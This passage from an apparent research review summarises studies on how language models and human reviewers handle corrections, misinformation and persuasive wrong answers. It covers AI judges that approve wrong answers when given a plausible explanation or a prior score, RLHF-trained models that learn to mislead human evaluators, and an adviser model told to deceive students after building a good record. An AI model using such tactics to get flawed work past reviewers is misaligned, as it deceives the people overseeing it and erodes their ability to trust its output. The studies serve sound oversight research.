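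Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, studied misunderstandings instead of lies. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash an ambiguous request and clarified it later. Pro completed 42.8% of tasks successfully, against 50.0% when the clarification came first, and Flash managed 45.7% against 55.4%. Even after the clarification, the models' work often kept features that belonged to the abandoned interpretation. Coding tasks had about twice as much of this residue as writing tasks, probably because a program builds early assumptions into its structure. Telling the model explicitly to discard its earlier interpretation reduced the problem. (Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

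Telling language models to look out for errors gives them only limited protection. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers put false information into questions that the models could otherwise answer, and told the models to correct any misinformation they found. Accuracy was still 10 to 72 percentage points below its original level. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models seldom retract their wrong answers unprompted, even when they have the knowledge to do so.

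Whether news is good or bad can also affect how far models revise their estimates. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave models matched evidence that a patient was getting better or worse. Strong evidence of decline moved their estimates almost 20 percentage points more than equally strong evidence of improvement. If the same holds for corrections, an all-clear would not fully undo an equally strong false alarm, whereas the two would cancel under a rule that adds the same amount for every report.

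### Reviewers who accept persuasive wrong answers

An AI that wants a bad answer approved will usually give reasons for it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges and found that, on average, they rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation came with the answer. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect than ordinary ones. Judges accepted answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" 36–39% of the time when an explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text didn't support the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

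Earlier verdicts can mislead a judge as well. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), judges corrected 21.6% of errors when they worked independently, but only 11.3% when they saw a previous score and the accompanying information.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tried something close to the hedged upgrade. Models checked documents for faults with the help of a record, and missed faults when the record had a gap. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the faults that the gap had made them miss, and Claude caught seven of eight. But the models also raised more false alarms, about as many as they had without any record. So a real reviewer who stops trusting the log also loses the help it gave her when it was right, and the ranking of four worlds doesn't show that loss.

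The study closest to the running example is *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), in which Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. At high effort, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have decided that the task didn't require the behaviour in question. A wrong approval therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer believed ¬f.

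Human reviewers have similar trouble. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and asked people to judge the results within 3 to 10 minutes. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

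In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to repeated advice from an AI. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five science and logic questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each. Depending on the group, the model's advice on the first four questions was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth question, it argued against whatever the student had answered, and its answer was right about half the time. Students whose model had been wrong on all four earlier questions still adopted its answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. Across all three groups, accuracy on the fifth question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

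The adviser was more dangerous with a good record. After giving four correct answers, the adviser tried to persuade 24 of the students of a false one, and 96% of them accepted it. The same strategy also works on Singleton and Booth's listener, who judges sources by the claims she can check.

In later experiments, people learned which model to trust only when they received feedback. With feedback, they followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. Even with feedback, the students in the first experiment could not tell why the model advising them was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them.

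Asking for arguments on both sides may help when nobody can supply the right answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people AI answers to hard exam problems, half of them wrong. They report that people accepted about 54% of the wrong answers when shown only the answer, 58% when also shown an argument for it, and 47% when shown arguments for and against. Each condition had only 25 people, so these differences could be due to chance. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who judged questions with a language model's help were no more accurate than the model alone, but those who had also seen arguments for both possible answers did better when the model's guess was wrong.
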